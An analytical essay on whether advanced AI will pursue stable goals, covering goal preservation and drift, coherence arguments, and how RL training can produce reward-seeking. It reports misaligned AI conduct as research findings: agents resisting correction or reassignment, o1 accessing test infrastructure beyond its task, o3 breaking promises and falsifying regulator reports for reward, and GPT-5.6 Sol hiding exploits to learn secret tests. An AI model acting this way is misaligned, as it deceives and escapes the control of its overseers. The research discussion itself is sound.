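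With revision, the agent also considers whether it should be trying to shorten waits. It may reason that waits matter because they harm patients, decide to minimise harm instead, and let people with sprained ankles wait all afternoon. The managers might approve of that change, but similar reasoning could lead the agent to divert money from the department to a vaccination programme. Alternatively, the agent may learn that the managers plan to reassign it to cutting costs, predict that waits would then rise, and try to prevent the reassignment. Revision could therefore lead the agent to change its own goal or make that goal much harder for the managers to change.

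### Why an agent might protect its goals

The argument that an advanced AI would tend to protect its goals goes back to "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, explains that a "drive" here is a tendency and needs no conscious urge behind it. The argument is that an agent judges every action by its present goal, including the action of changing that goal. If *U* is its present utility function and *U*′ a possible replacement, the agent uses *U* to score both a future in which it keeps *U* and one in which it switches to *U*′.

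Suppose the hospital agent expects to cut the average wait by 30 minutes if it keeps its goal, and by 5 minutes if it switches to saving money. Its present goal is only to shorten waits, so it should keep that goal. The money saved after a switch would matter only under the new goal, which the agent does not yet have. The same calculation gives it a reason to resist correction by its managers.

The conclusion holds for an agent that maximises one fixed scale and can predict the effects of its actions, but real systems may not meet those conditions. Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, points out that only a perfect predictive model could guarantee that an agent never changes its goal. With an imperfect model, an action that seemed harmless might alter the goal by accident. Dennis adds that many systems don't simply maximise. Some choose an action that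 is good enough and quick to find. Others have goals they can complete, such as making enough paper clips, and an agent with a completed goal has less reason to defend it.

Even a perfect maximiser might change its goal on purpose. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that doing so could help an AI to cooperate and bargain. Suppose a hospital's AI aims to cut waiting times, and an ambulance service's AI will share its forecasts only with systems that also value quick ambulance journeys, which it can check by inspecting their code. If the forecasts would let the hospital's AI cut waits by 40 minutes instead of 30, adding a concern for ambulances would serve its original goal. It would then judge the next bargain by the mixed goal, so a series of bargains could leave it with a goal very different from its original instruction.

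### Why an agent might change its goals

Wolfhart Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) disputes the assumption that an agent's goals are separate from its understanding of the world. A goal's meaning depends partly on the agent's beliefs. An AI that maximises paper clips would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left to hold together. Technical definitions don't fully solve the problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Similarly, the hospital agent must decide whether a wait begins at registration or when the ambulance arrives, and its answer may change as it learns how the hospital works.

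This part of the argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the changes would be large. An agent that starts counting time spent in ambulances is still trying to shorten waits, and may follow the managers' intention more closely than before.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that goals need justification. It would know that a goal has force only because of some value it serves, and would adopt only goals it judged valid. Totschnig concludes that people don't need to fear an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but that they also can't control a superhuman AI by choosing its goals.

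This argument is weaker, because a system could understand justification without that understanding affecting what it pursues. Many smokers agree that they have no good reason to smoke and still want a cigarette. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, and Luke Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of some other goal. Totschnig's conclusion requires an agent whose judgements about what is worthwhile control its goals. Developers might build such an agent, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

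Frequent changes of goal would not answer this question either. Dennis describes an agent whose final goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something else. Many people would call it fully autonomous, although its final goal never changes.

### GOLEM and goals that survive self-modification

An agent that rewrites its own code could lose its goal without deciding to. Goertzel called this "goal drift" in a 2008 blog post, *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. In *GOLEM* (2014), he proposed a design that might prevent it, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. This is an outer structure that developers could wrap around many kinds of AI system, and it includes a powerful but narrow AI that estimates probabilities. Goertzel argues informally that such a system might radically improve its own intelligence and still keep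 its initial goals.

Under a design like this, the hospital's agent could write a faster version of its planning software. The outer structure would hold a copy of the original goal and a method for scoring outcomes against it. The narrow AI would estimate how likely each outcome was under the new software, and the structure would install the software only if its expected score beat the old version's. After many upgrades the planner might have nothing in common with the first one, but every replacement would have been judged against the original goal.

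The narrow AI has the hardest task in this arrangement, because it must predict the behaviour of a planner more capable than any in its records. A fixed outer structure may also fail. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that immutable parts would hold in systems at or above human level, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around them and the system might persuade or bribe someone to change them.

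Goertzel's newer proposal is to give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Some aim for stability, and others allow change at a moderate pace. The stability version uses a result called the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be the rule that turns the system's present goals *x* into its goals after one round of revision, and let *d* measure the distance between two sets of goals. Suppose that for some number *c* below 1, and for all *x* and *y*:

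*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

Repeated revision then converges on a single set of goals that further revision leaves unchanged. For example, let *x* be the weight the hospital agent puts on short waits as opposed to safety, and let *F*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.5*x* be the weight after one revision. An agent that starts with a weight of 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, while one that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55. Both approach 0.6.

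The theorem therefore guarantees that the goals settle, but the revision rule determines which goals they settle on. To preserve the original goal, designers would need a rule that makes the system settle on exactly that goal. Goertzel's own version uses probability distributions over the system's states instead of a single number, and only sketches the proofs. Goertzel accepts that the problem has no fully general and realistic solution.

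### Language models at the top of the stack

Both the argument for protecting goals and the argument for changing them are hard to apply to language models, because a model contains no explicit statement of its final goals. The hospital agent's instruction is in its prompt, but its tendency to follow instructions comes from training. Suppose it finishes analysing patient records and considers why it did so. It analysed them to shorten waits, and it was shortening waits because a manager asked, but its plan contains no reason for doing what managers ask. Its past behaviour might fit a goal of serving people's intentions, of caring for patients, or of carrying out whatever its latest text suggests. These goals lead to the same actions on an ordinary day, but could lead to very different ones if the agent gained control of the hospital.

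Reasoning of this kind could change what a system pursues, and Omohundro's argument doesn't rule that out. The agent is trying to find out what its goal is, which would normally help it achieve that goal, rather than choosing to give up a goal it already knows. If it has long-term memory, a single conclusion could affect all its later work. Once it had settled on an answer, it would have a reason to protect it, so revision might make its goals less stable at first and then harder to change.

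Training could make an AI attend to its own goals more or less. An agent that abandons long tasks to think about its purpose will score badly, so training discourages that. But training also rewards moving between subgoals and working out what a user really meant, and an agent could apply the same skills to its final goals.

Lucassen and colleagues describe a related danger. An agent may behave well only because it has never examined some high-level goal that it would reject on reflection, and it becomes more likely to examine that goal as it gets better at stepping back. They looked for early signs in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The models had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the standard formula if factoring failed. The researchers interrupted them at intervals to ask whether a change of approach was needed. GPT-4 became more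 likely to recommend a change shortly before the point where it had switched, while GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern. GPT-4 also chose to remove every inconsistency the researchers pointed out in its preferences among playing cards.

This evidence is weak. The answers varied substantially with the wording of the question about changing approach. The researchers meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but two of those printed in the paper can be, including one that GPT-3.5 had already solved when it recommended another method. The equation test also examined only a low-level choice, since switching methods doesn't change the goal of solving the equation.

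Newer experiments suggest that models can report their goals with some accuracy. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) examined the goals that agents stated after long simulations, some of more than 140,000 tokens (word fragments). The stated goals generally matched the agents' behaviour, but the longer an agent had spent on an intermediate goal, the further its stated goal moved from the original instruction. An agent can therefore describe its current goal correctly and still fail to monitor it by comparing it with that instruction.

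*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. When researchers asked the models to reflect on their goals, they gave power-seeking and deceptive answers, so reflection revealed their bad goals without removing them. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness also correlated strongly with their measured harmfulness.

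Advanced AI systems may not examine their final goals much. Carlsmith observes that some people are not much inclined to reflect systematically on their goals but still do other difficult thinking well, so more capable AIs may not need such reflection either. Developers have a reason to train systems for monitoring and arbitration, because both improve results that can be measured. Revising final goals has no such clear benefit, and may arise mostly as a by-product of training systems to step back and interpret instructions.

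## Do capability, training and markets push AI towards tighter goal pursuit than ours?

Three pressures could push AI systems to pursue goals more tightly than people do. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a capable agent has some reason to remove the inconsistencies. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, which often includes persistence. Customers pay for systems that get results without supervision. Grace observes that each of these pressures has only finite strength, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. A pressure's effect depends on how quickly it changes real systems and which of Ngo's six dimensions it changes.

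### A booking agent that pays to go in a circle

Suppose a company's AI agent books hotel rooms for visitors, and three hotels charge the same price. Between any two, the agent prefers the one with better reviews, unless the other is more than 10 minutes closer to the office.

| Hotel | Review score | Walk to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 9.0 | 24 minutes |
| Bridge | 8.5 | 16 minutes |
| Castle | 8.0 | 8 minutes |

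The agent prefers the Anchor to the Bridge and the Bridge to the Castle, because their travel times differ by only 8 minutes in each case and it goes by the reviews. But it prefers the Castle to the Anchor, because the Castle is 16 minutes closer. Its preferences form a circle, even though the rule it follows looks sensible.

A trader who holds rooms at all three hotels can profit from this by charging €1 per swap. The agent starts with a room at the Anchor and pays €1 to move to the Castle. It pays another €1 to swap the Castle for the Bridge, and a third euro to swap the Bridge for the Anchor. It now has the room it started with and is €3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's budget runs out.

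Coherence arguments extend this reasoning from circular preferences to every departure from utility maximisation. They usually draw on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, about preferences between gambles. It has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
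- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks any of the conditions will sometimes lose something it could have kept, and a capable agent would notice these losses and correct itself until it behaved like a utility maximiser.

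### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. To construct one, let *h* be a complete history of everything that happens, including the agent's own actions:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the agent's program would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise

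By this measure, the booking agent scores a perfect 1 while paying to switch among the three hotels. A robot that only twitches also scores 1 for the utility function built from its own program. Neither plans or has any use for extra resources, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed in any worrying sense.

The money pump seems to show more than this because we assume that the agent cares about rooms and money. On the scale above, the €3 is no loss, since *U* doesn't count money. A coherence argument therefore can't show that a system will have goals about outcomes in the world. But if a system already has such goals, the argument gives it a reason to pursue them without waste. A company gives its agent goals of this kind when it sets a travel budget and judges the agent on the rooms it books.

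### Avoiding losses without maximising

Even an agent that cares about outcomes may be able to avoid these losses without becoming a utility maximiser. The coherence argument depends on the claim that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the theorems people cite don't establish this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes its four conditions as given and contains nothing about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

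Completeness is especially hard to defend in this way. Suppose another booking agent prefers a room at the Anchor with breakfast to the same room without it, but has no preference between either of these and a room at the Castle. It might swap the Anchor with breakfast for the Castle, then swap the Castle for the Anchor without breakfast. Each swap looks acceptable by itself, but after both the agent has the room it started with, minus the breakfast.

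Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the Anchor with breakfast, so it refuses the Anchor without breakfast and stays at the Castle. It avoids the loss even though its preferences are still incomplete. The same policy limits the damage from circular preferences. The first booking agent would lose only €1, because it would pay €1 to move from the Anchor to the Castle but then refuse the Bridge, which it likes less than the Anchor it gave up.

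In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines a version of the argument with two premises: advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility can do so. It follows that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails, although working out why is informative about how to model advanced systems.

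The losses push an agent towards coherence more strongly the more often it meets someone able to exploit it. The Dutch adults in the consistency test could have wasted around 12% of their budgets on average, but people like them hold jobs and run companies, and traders rarely exploit them by selling them a series of swaps that leaves them back where they started with less money. An AI agent that made thousands of deals a day with other programs would be more exposed, since a program could search for circular preferences and repeat any profitable swap within seconds. But the agent's owner could respond by limiting how often it trades, which is easier than rebuilding its preferences.

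### Repairing one inconsistency and leaving another

An agent that tries to become more coherent may not succeed. Grace imagines one with these preferences about fruit:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, since it can also get from pears to oranges by way of apples and bananas. It corrects this by valuing the two equally:

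apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The preferences still run in a circle, and Grace describes the new version as exactly as incoherent as the old one. Measured by a money pump, the new version does slightly better. Before the repair, a trader could charge the agent €1 to swap an apple for a pear, €1 to swap the pear for an orange, nothing to swap the orange for a banana and €1 to swap the banana for an apple, a total of €3. After the repair, the agent no longer pays to swap the pear for the orange, so each circuit costs it €2, and it can still lose everything if the trader keeps repeating the circuit.

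Grace guesses that changes like this are rarer than changes that make an agent more coherent, but is unsure. The example shows that a mind corrects itself using the judgement it already has, which may be poor. A series of local repairs could produce a consistent ranking, another circular one, or a consistent one that nobody would recognise as sensible.

Ngo adds that a system able to modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic, because more agentic systems are better at achieving their goals. People try to become better organised for much the same reason. This incentive affects only systems that already have goals and enough control over their own workings to act on it. For most systems so far, training has had far more influence on how agentic they are.

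### Does intelligence bring agency with it?

Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that it won't arise without selection. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing without itself being very goal-directed. Ngo could imagine language models learning to answer questions no human can answer, while having none of the six dimensions of agency.

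Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for machines and vice versa, supports this view. People find scientific research difficult but want things without effort, so an AI researcher might be easier to build than an AI with human-like desires. People see understanding the world and changing it as closely connected, perhaps only because evolution selected our ancestors for their ability to improve their own situations.

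Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it reliably produces that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose an AI has to open a factory, but a supplier goes bankrupt, a permit arrives late and the only qualified engineer resigns. Nobody could list every such problem in advance, so a system that succeeds must keep finding new routes to the same result.

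Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training a system to succeed at hard problems also trains it to behave as though it wants things, and that these wants won't be the ones its developers intended. One of their examples is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve a secret string from a server. The server had failed to start because of a set-up mistake, but the model found a way into the system that managed the test servers, started the server and had it print the string.

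The o1 case is good evidence of flexibility, since the model found a route the testers had not planned. It is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because the model had no further use for the string once the test ended. Soares's argument has the same limit. A system that opens a factory must keep that aim for months, but it could drop the aim when the factory opens and take up its next assignment.

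Ngo also accepts that some kinds of training select for agency. In an open-ended environment, agents that think about the long-term effects of their actions generally do better. Competition strengthens this effect because an agent gains from considering more plans over a longer period than its rivals do. So the disagreement is partly about what developers train systems to do, and developers increasingly train them for long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models then could manage tasks that took a skilled person about an hour, and later models can manage much longer ones.

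### Why rewards strengthen traits that nobody rewards

Much of this progress comes from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Even if the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, training can strengthen anything that tends to accompany a pass.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this effect with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Let *z* be 1 if an attempt shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w* be the attempt's reward. If training favours attempts in proportion to their rewards, the share of attempts with the trait changes by:

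change in share = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Suppose that in 10 of 100 attempts a model keeps looking for new methods after its first one fails, and that 80% of these attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the other 90. The average reward is 0.44 and the covariance between persistence and reward is 0.036. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives a rise of about 8 percentage points in the share of persistent attempts, from 10% to 18%. If the success rates stay the same, two more rounds raise it to 31% and then 47%. Real training changes a model less directly, but the example shows how persistence could spread even though the grader never checks for it.

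The equation also implies that persistence won't spread if fixed habits succeed as often as flexible planning, because the covariance is then zero and training gives planning no advantage. A model that sees the same kind of task thousands of times can do well with habits, as a commuter can on a familiar route.

More varied training changes this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If the tasks are all alike, a habit suited to them can earn reward 1,000 times.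 If they come from 100 different environments, a habit that works in only one can earn reward about 10 times, while a general strategy can still earn it 1,000 times.

One such general strategy is to work out what the grader wants and provide it. *Physics of RL* studies this strategy in a toy model, where it competes with behaviours that score well without any thought of reward. Even when the strategy was very rare at the start, it became dominant by the end if the training was varied enough. The rarer it was at the start, the more variety was needed, roughly following a power law. The toy model can't show whether the training of real systems is varied enough for the strategy to dominate.

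### Testing whether models work for the grader

As long as a grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to help its users, so the two are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour.

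The method trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one style of Python code and users favour another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers measure how much the copies differ in style. If each copy uses the style that the grader favours in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

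The documents need to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, when documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please users.

The team first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four coding tests. The unmodified model already favoured the grader, which may explain part of that result.

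The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability, without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. European Union law was a control that should have had little influence on how a model writes code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, whichever party opposed it. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to instructions from any authority.

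Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was then given a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and a leadership that wanted honesty, while the other described a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted tasks completed.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
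|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

This sensitivity is a form of goal-directedness. Coding style, promises and regulatory reports have little in common, but the late checkpoint's behaviour in all of them depended on what it believed the grader would reward. That is evidence of coherence across tasks and of a kind of self-awareness, since the model had to represent the process scoring it. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead the model's aims extended. A model might pursue a high score for its own sake, or to avoid modification and gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues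 count both as reward-seeking.

The increase was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but smaller and less certain in two of the other coding tests. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and judged that none accounted for the change. The experiment shows a trend within one model's training. It had no human comparison group, and people also change their behaviour when they learn what an examiner rewards, so it can't show whether the model does this more or less than people.

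*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its RL training, and did not find the same effect. The study was a project for a training course, and Olmo's RL may have differed from o3's in amount or variety, but the result suggests that RL doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

Training that directly rewards cheating has a stronger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Switching the grader's preference changed its coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training had a smaller effect on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, where the change rose from 2 points to 15. Newer models cheat without such training. When METR evaluated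 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

### Habits that training leaves in place

RL could also make a model more rigid, by rewarding the usual action so often that the model stops responding to unusual circumstances. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with a game in which a key, the familiar tool, usually worked but a hammer was sometimes better. Before RL, the models hedged between the two much like the text they had learned from. Because the key won most of the rewarded games, one might expect RL to make them rely on it even more.

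RL generally made the models more decisive in the right direction. When the evidence conflicted with the familiar choice, their decisions moved towards the better option in all six versions of the training. In one condition, the switch to the hammer appeared in only 1 in 23 decisions in the original text. Even so, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs that compared small groups of attempts, and RL closed 83% of the gap between the models and the best possible policy.

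When the models had seen the switch even more rarely, RL strengthened the familiar choice and could leave them worse off than they were without RL. The models also didn't become better at weighing evidence in general. This suggests RL produces tight goal pursuit where the training includes enough successful examples, and may entrench habits elsewhere. An AI system could be more flexible than a person on tasks like those in its training, but less flexible in rare situations, where a person might stop and think.

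### From training tasks to larger goals

Training tasks are usually much smaller than the goals that worry people most. RL normally proceeds in episodes, separate attempts that are each rewarded on their own. A model that spent one episode gathering money for later ones would score badly in that episode, and Shah notes that training would therefore select against it. This directly discourages goals that extend beyond an episode.

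The discouragement works only if the longer goal changes what the model does during training. Ngo gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for each mathematics problem it solves but never has a chance to acquire more computers. It might learn the goal of solving problems by thinking about them, or by any means available. Both goals would produce the same behaviour in training, but only the second would give the AI a reason to take over a data centre. Ngo thinks the narrower goal seems more natural for this kind of task.

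But goals can also expand. People evolved in small groups and were never selected for caring about distant centuries, yet some devote their lives to effects on the whole world. An AI that repeatedly earns rewards for gathering resources in a simulation might similarly learn to gather as many as it can anywhere. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how goals generalise in RL agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 test environments unlike the training ones. Salient features were an important influence on how the agents generalised, so an agent's goal can depend on what stands out in its training as well as on what its developers meant to reward.

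Developers can also change what they reward. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens consequentialist reasoning, because it is good at achieving outcomes. Another replies that developers can reward a good result only if the model reached it through principled reasoning. This would weaken the pressure towards pure consequentialism, but it would require a grader that can judge the reasoning, and a reward-seeking model would have a motive to make its reasoning look principled.

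### What customers will pay for

Shah sets out an economic argument that starts from the fact that people are at least partly goal-directed. They want AI to help them reach their goals, so they will build systems that pursue those goals. With a system that only answers questions, someone still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. Grace similarly describes the appeal of goal-directed AI as the automation of high-level strategy.

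Goal-directed systems may also find solutions that people would miss. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with move 37 of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move helped it win. A system that only imitated experts would have been unlikely to play it. Ngo expects the advantage to be larger on broader tasks. The head of a company, for instance, has to compare actions by effects that may take years to appear, and an AI in that job would need to do the same.

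Shah points out that the argument strictly applies to the person and the AI together. A manager could decide each morning what an AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Together they would pursue long-term goals, even though the AI had none. This arrangement would be much less goal-directed on scale than an AI in full charge, though Shah warns that powerful optimisation over a single day could still be unsafe. The arrangement also becomes less attractive as the AI improves, because once the AI makes better strategic decisions than the manager, each decision left to the manager makes the results worse.

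Grace replies that customers will want only limited goal-directedness. If systems close to utility maximisers tend to cause great harm when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause smaller harms that customers notice and dislike. Similarly, employers often prefer to hire people who predictably follow the rules over people who advance the company in unexpected ways. So buyers may choose systems that achieve most of what they want but stop well short of maximising.

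Suppose a retailer is choosing an AI system to set its prices, with the following yearly effects in millions of euros.

| System | Extra revenue | Damage to the retailer | Damage to others | Net gain for the retailer | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed set of pricing rules | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Plans within set limits | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Comes close to maximising revenue | 13 | 8 | 20 | 5 | −15 |

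The retailer does best with the system that plans within limits, as Grace's reply predicts, but society as a whole would do best with the fixed rules. Grace also accepts that, because some of the harm falls on other people, the market will probably favour more agency than is good for society.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022), the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein reply that AI doesn't need to come close to ideal utility maximisation to be dangerous, and that ambitious tasks may require enough goal-directedness to make it dangerous. A system that is only as goal-directed as a human but much more capable could still do a lot of damage. In the retailer's case, the best system to buy could fall well short of maximising and still be too dangerous to use.

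Grace's reply also depends on buyers seeing the damage before they commit. If neither planning system did visible harm during a trial, the retailer would compare 13 with 10 and buy the near-maximiser. Reward-seeking could cause this mistake, since a model that behaves well when it expects a grader to check its work may behave differently after the trial. Grace's argument is strong where damage is frequent, visible and falls on the buyer. It is weaker for rare disasters and for harm to third parties, which may call for liability law or regulation. Competition between firms could weaken it further.

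### Which dimensions each pressure favours

| Pressure | Dimensions it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from inconsistent preferences | Coherence | Weak for most systems; stronger for those that trade constantly or can modify themselves |
| Training on long, difficult tasks | Planning, flexibility and consequentialism | Strong within the kinds of task that training covers |
| Training across many graded tasks | Coherence and self-awareness | Moderate: clear in o3's training, absent in the Olmo test |
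| Demand for systems that work unsupervised | Planning, flexibility and scale | Strong until the buyer sees and pays for the side effects |

Of all the dimensions, scale gets the least direct support from training, because rewards stop when an episode ends. Most of the pressure to increase it comes from customers, and that pressure will grow if they hand over projects that last for years. AI systems seem most likely to exceed people in planning and consequentialism, because they can compare many more plans and training penalises them for drifting away from the task. Such a system might carry out each assignment more single-mindedly than any employee would, but still have no aim that connects one assignment to the next.

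## Can a highly capable mind be loosely organised?

A system that takes up a new aim with each assignment is still organised around goals, if only one at a time. Some researchers think that minds far more capable than ours could be more loosely organised, with explicit goals guiding only part of what they do. They argue that explicit goal pursuit takes too much computation to run a whole mind, and that goals form and change through intelligent activity rather than directing it from outside.

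### A brilliant mind with a pointless goal

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel debated the question in writing over several months. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Goertzel was developing OpenCog, an open-source design for AGI. They discussed a machine that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, for the reasons Omohundro had given. Goertzel doubted that anyone could build it, and he gave a four-step argument for this in the first part of the exchange.

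| Step | Support that Goertzel gives |
|---|---|
| 1. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes. | A reason, stated without figures |
| 2. A highly intelligent system in the real world may therefore have to run partly on implicit processes, outside its deliberate thinking. | An inference from step 1 |
| 3. Such a system may naturally drift away from certain goals and towards others. | An inference from step 2, offered as a possibility |
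| 4. The Mickey Mouse goal is one it would drift away from, so a brilliant mind devoted to that goal may not be feasible. | A "strong intuition", with no rigorous argument |

Step 1 is well supported. An AI that runs a town library might aim to maximise loans by choosing five books to buy each month from a list of 1,000. Scoring each book separately might not find the best set, because a second new cookbook attracts fewer extra loans than the first. There are about 8 trillion possible sets of five, so an AI that scored a million sets a second would need more than three months to compare them. A routine, such as buying what readers at similar libraries borrowed most, takes less than a second. Faster computers don't remove the problem, because allowing a sixth book multiplies the number of sets by about 166.

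Step 2 follows, because any real library AI would need routines like this. But a goal can still control a routine. If the AI's buying routine drifts towards thrillers and other readers stop coming, the drop will show up in the monthly loan figures, and the AI can change the routine to serve its goal, which has stayed the same.

Step 3 requires the implicit processes to change the goal itself, or the standard the system uses to check its progress. This happens to people. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may end up caring about race times and eating more to improve them. Goertzel's argument makes it plausible that an AI could change in a similar way, but doesn't show how often or how much it would.

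Step 4 also requires goals to drift in a particular direction. Unless something makes worthwhile goals more stable than pointless ones, an AI could as easily drift from helping readers to keeping the shelves perfectly tidy. Goertzel roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to arrive at if it could interact flexibly with the universe and revise its top-level goals. That definition makes step 4 nearly true by definition for systems that revise their goals freely, but leaves open what happens to systems that don't. Goertzel also fairly pointed out that the Singularity Institute had no rigorous argument that the Mickey Mouse machine was possible in the real world.

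### Planning and "optimisation power"

Muehlhauser replied in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that intelligent systems work out plans likely to fulfil their final goals instead of just carrying out fixed rules, and that a superhuman system would look for a way around any rule that hindered it. Muehlhauser couldn't see why such a system would decide that its goal was stupid and replace it when it had a reason to preserve it.

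Muehlhauser's reply is a good one if the machine deliberates about its goal, but a goal can drift without a decision. The runner never weighs slimming against racing and then chooses racing. A system that foresaw drift could guard against it, for example with a design like Goertzel's own GOLEM, but guarding a goal is itself explicit goal pursuit and takes resources. The reply also assumes that planning for the final goal governs the whole system, which Goertzel disputed.

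Muehlhauser also suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimisation power". This means, roughly, an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences, across a very broad range of possible preferences and environments. A machine with enormous optimisation power and the final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

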